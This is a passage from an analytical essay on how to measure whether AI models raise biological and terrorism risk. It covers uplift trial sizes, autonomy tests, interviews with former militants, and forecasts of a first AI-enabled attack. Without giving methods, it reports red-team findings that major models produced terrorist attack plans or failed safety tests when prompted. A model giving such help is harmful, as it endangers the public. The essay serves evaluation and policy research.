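Organisers would need 870 participants to detect a doubling. At 39 four-hour sessions each, those participants would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory, nearly six times as many as in 2025. If forecasters are right that about 7 per cent of novices with 2026 models will succeed, the next repeat would need more than 4,000 participants to distinguish that rate from 5 per cent.

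A large trial would also make a finding of no difference more informative. If 22 people in each group of 435 succeeded, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates would run from about 0.56 to 1.8. That should persuade someone who expects models to double a typical novice's chances that they don't, but it need not reassure someone who, like Amodei, worries about a few unusual people. A group of 435 has only a 35 per cent chance of including a novice of a kind that makes up one in 1,000, and a 95 per cent chance would take a group of about 3,000.

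### Choosing the tasks and the comparison

Trials need fewer participants if the tasks are easier or the participants have some training. If 30 per cent succeed without AI, 42 people in each group are enough to detect a doubling of the success rate. But an easy task may leave out the obstacles that would stop an attacker, so a sceptic could dismiss a positive result. A series of harmless tasks of increasing difficulty would show the difficulty at which AI stops helping. For trained biologists, who would complete many of the tasks anyway, the time taken and number of attempts may reveal more than success rates.

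Some researchers think the pursuit of statistical power is a mistake. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a protocol tried out on volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because regulators do not currently need one unambiguous answer. It favors describing in detail how AI changes what people do. The later recount of the Active Site notebooks supports this approach, since it explained much that the success rates could not. However, a threshold for releasing a model requires a yes or no, and a detailed description leaves each side free to stress the parts it likes. A good trial would fix one main measure in advance and also keep detailed records.

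*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what a small trial does and does not have the power to show. It also warns that the comparison group may not be free of AI. Search engines increasingly include AI-written answers, and participants may use a chatbot at home or talk to one another. These problems would make a model look less useful than it is, so as AI spreads, a null result will become less reassuring unless organisers supervise the work closely. A trial whose volunteers give up after a bad week also reveals little about what someone with a stronger reason to continue could do. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the field has virtually no established standards of best practice.

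Nobody can run a trial of this size for every new model. More realistically, researchers could repeat the same tasks each year and give every new model the cheaper written tests. After several rounds, they would know whether written scores predict success in the lab. If they do, sceptics would have a reason to accept the written tests; otherwise, developers would have to stop treating high scores as a warning.

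A third group of participants could use the best existing open model, altered as an attacker would alter it. Comparing this group with the internet group would show how much open models already help, and comparing it with the group using a new model would show how much more help that model's release might add. The published assessments of open releases have had to estimate this added help from computer-based tests or very small trials.

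### Tests of autonomy

Chan and colleagues want researchers to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and to report each for different kinds of user. Measuring them separately would help with the dispute over autonomy, because sceptics expect agents to be weakest at physical work and recovery.

To test recovery safely, organisers could plant a fault in a harmless experiment and compare how often beginners with an agent, beginners with a chatbot and trained biologists without AI find and correct it. If beginners with an agent did as well as the biologists, that would greatly weaken the claim that beginners' lack of expertise will keep protecting the public. If they did no better than beginners with a chatbot, the novice trials would remain a useful guide.

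A negative result might still be temporary. The work on the laboratory protocol involved AI that could handle video, voice and text, and immature interfaces made some of the problems worse. An agent that fails because its camera view is poor may succeed a year later with a better view and the same underlying model.

No one can safely test whether AI could design a new human pathogen. Responsible researchers would not try, so the absence of a published case provides little reassurance. Researchers can use viruses that infect bacteria to see whether AI designs are working more often and differing more from natural viruses, but these experiments can't show how a new virus would spread among people.

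### Evidence from people who have planned attacks

Evidence about motive has to come from real cases. In 2025 and 2026 the researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Her article, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire as *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, describes how the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and secrecy. The uses she lists are conventional, and she says they have not yet reached the scale of a catastrophic attack.

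Those who are worried can point out that a violent group adopted AI early and that outsiders took about two years to learn of it. Sceptics can reply that the group used AI to get better at what it already did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise expects the effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Interviews would separate the two views better if researchers also asked whether anyone had considered a biological weapon and why they dropped the idea. Answers like "we didn't know how" would support Amodei, while answers like "a bomb was simpler" would support the sceptics.

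Tests of what a model will tell a self-declared terrorist are less useful for this purpose. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed its safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The test doesn't measure whether someone could act on the answers, so a sceptic who thinks information was never the main obstacle could accept the result without changing their mind. The group also found no evidence that terrorists were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. But Juelich found a good deal of AI use by asking former fighters, so how much misuse is known depends partly on where people look.

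Controls on materials are easier to check. Officials can audit how many DNA suppliers verify their customers, before and after new rules take effect. If nearly all do, people worried about AI-enabled attacks should expect fewer attempts to succeed. Scientists who consider existing controls sufficient should reconsider if many suppliers don't verify their customers.

### Predictions about a first attack

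The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Its co-authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who explained some of the group's expectations in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). They define a major event as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

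Casper expects the attacker to use either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction would be hard to disprove. Juelich notes that in November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. If that makes all four poorly safeguarded, the prediction covers nearly every important model. The prediction would also be true whether the attacker used an open model or a closed one, so by itself it can't show how much releasing weights adds to the risk. Even if the attacker used an open model, we wouldn't know whether a closed one would have worked just as well. Counting known cases could also make open models look safer than they are, because investigators would have no developer's records of how those models were used.

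Casper is less certain about biology than about hacking, because there is less open research and no major incident so far. He says that in an attack in India, people consulted AI models about harmful substances such as ricin, but adds that nobody knows how capable the models are. If the first major event is a cyberattack, neither side will have much reason to change its mind about biology, because sceptics will say that biology is harder and many worried people already expect hacking to come first. A biological attack would be stronger evidence, but 50 casualties from a toxin would not show that anyone could start an epidemic.

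The first AI-assisted attack to kill many people might not involve hacking or biology. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI developers to treat conventional threats as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. If terrorists with good AI models kept choosing bombs and drones, that would support the view that they prefer simple methods, but it would be weaker evidence about a loner who wants to kill indiscriminately.

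Some of Casper's forecasts about timing are easier to check than others. He says that open models stay about six months behind closed ones and that an open model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. That can be checked soon, but it concerns hacking rather than biology. His statement that "something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so it can never be proved wrong. A prediction could help settle the disagreement over biology only if it named a deadline, a level of harm and a standard for deciding whether AI made the difference, and if the two sides gave it very different probabilities.

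### What quiet years can show

Years without an attack are weak evidence. Righetti's central estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic are 0.15 per cent without certain advances in AI and 1 per cent with them, and the past 25 years barely help to distinguish between these rates. It would take about 350 years without an epidemic to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the higher rate by nearly 7 to 1, but on Righetti's assumptions it would also kill 2.5 million people.

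Smaller incidents happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner and with less harm, but they still accumulate slowly. If public ricin incidents in the United States rose from one to two every three years, ten years of data would show a statistically significant increase only about a third of the time. Records of abandoned plots, blocked purchases and suspicious requests to AI models would be more numerous, but better detection can raise those counts even when the danger hasn't changed. Companies and police would therefore have to record how much effort they put into detection along with the cases they found.

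An attack would also be an unreliable test, because people under threat often learn the wrong lesson. The anthrax letters of 2001 greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, according to CTC Sentinel (2026). In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have, and terrorists went on to experiment only with crude weapons of low lethality, as Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts. That history supports the sceptics, though the article also argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier militants could not. Casper says the risk of a bad response is one reason to study an attack before it happens. He hopes to help prevent the first attack or, failing that, to improve the discussion afterwards so that there isn't another.

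### Who could produce evidence that both sides trust

Much of what people know about AI misuse comes from the AI companies, as Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* points out. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times calls the first of its kind in the world. The lab is meant to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines and ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and hopes to give the lab access to its leading models.

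The lab could have the money and access that most outside researchers lack. But up to two-thirds of its funding could come from companies whose models it might evaluate, and its task of promoting AI in medicine could conflict with publishing alarming results. The lab would be more credible if public money paid for the uplift trials, researchers registered their methods in advance, and the companies had no say over publication.

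Independent evaluators such as SecureBio, RAND and Active Site have produced most of the evidence that outsiders can examine. But the field is small, and people move between evaluators and developers. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study in which novices did four times as well with AI on written tasks, worked at Scale AI at the time and has been at OpenAI since June. This is a reason to have more than one group repeat an important result, though it doesn't make the study biased.

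The two sides could also design a study together. They would choose the task, the comparison and the main measure, and each would write down in advance how every possible result would change their view. They would need to define their terms clearly, because vague forecasts rarely settle anything. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forum post, predicted that by late 2025 AI would be able to "support human novices" in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. Because "support" can mean either giving novices useful answers or helping them do the work successfully, a worried reader can say that better advice from models has proved the forecast right, while a sceptic can cite the Active Site trial as evidence against it.

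The nearest existing example is the survey by Parry and colleagues, who asked forecasters how trial results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. The median estimate was 1.3 per cent if half of novices with models succeeded at the core tasks, and 0.3 per cent if only one in 20 did. A tenfold difference in laboratory success therefore changed the estimated risk only about fourfold. Sceptics and worried people would need to agree about the barriers outside the laboratory before any trial could bring their risk estimates together.

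Written commitments would also expose people who would revise their estimates in only one direction. Suppose someone puts the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, would raise that estimate to 0.7 per cent after an alarming trial, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the trial will be alarming. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to 0.2 per cent if it is not (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3). Likewise, a sceptic who would lower their estimate after a null result must be willing to raise it after a positive one.

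A joint study would need disclosure rules before it began, since a strong positive result would tell attackers which model to use. The organisers could publish the design, the number of participants and the size of the effect, and show conversations and technical records only to a panel that included informed sceptics. They should promise to publish a summary whatever they find, because otherwise outsiders would be left guessing why nothing was published. If the model has open weights, the study needs to finish before release, while the developer can still act on the result.

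### Disagreements that would remain

Better evidence can bring people closer on how likely a danger is without making them agree on what to do. If trials convinced everyone that the probability was 10 per cent, someone who thinks missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as taking a needless precaution would act, while someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would wait. They would agree on what to do only if new evidence moved their estimate below about 1 per cent or above 50 per cent.

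People would also still disagree about what to assume where no safe experiment exists. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two long-standing critics of apocalyptic claims about technology, argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes systematically developing scenarios of catastrophes that nobody has yet observed. Sceptics will regard such scenarios as guesses that need proof, even if worried people see no other way to prepare for something that has never happened.

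A trial cannot settle how to weigh a cheaper model for a hospital or a small company against a slightly higher chance of an epidemic among people who never agreed to the risk. It also cannot settle whether a company, a government or an international body should make that decision.
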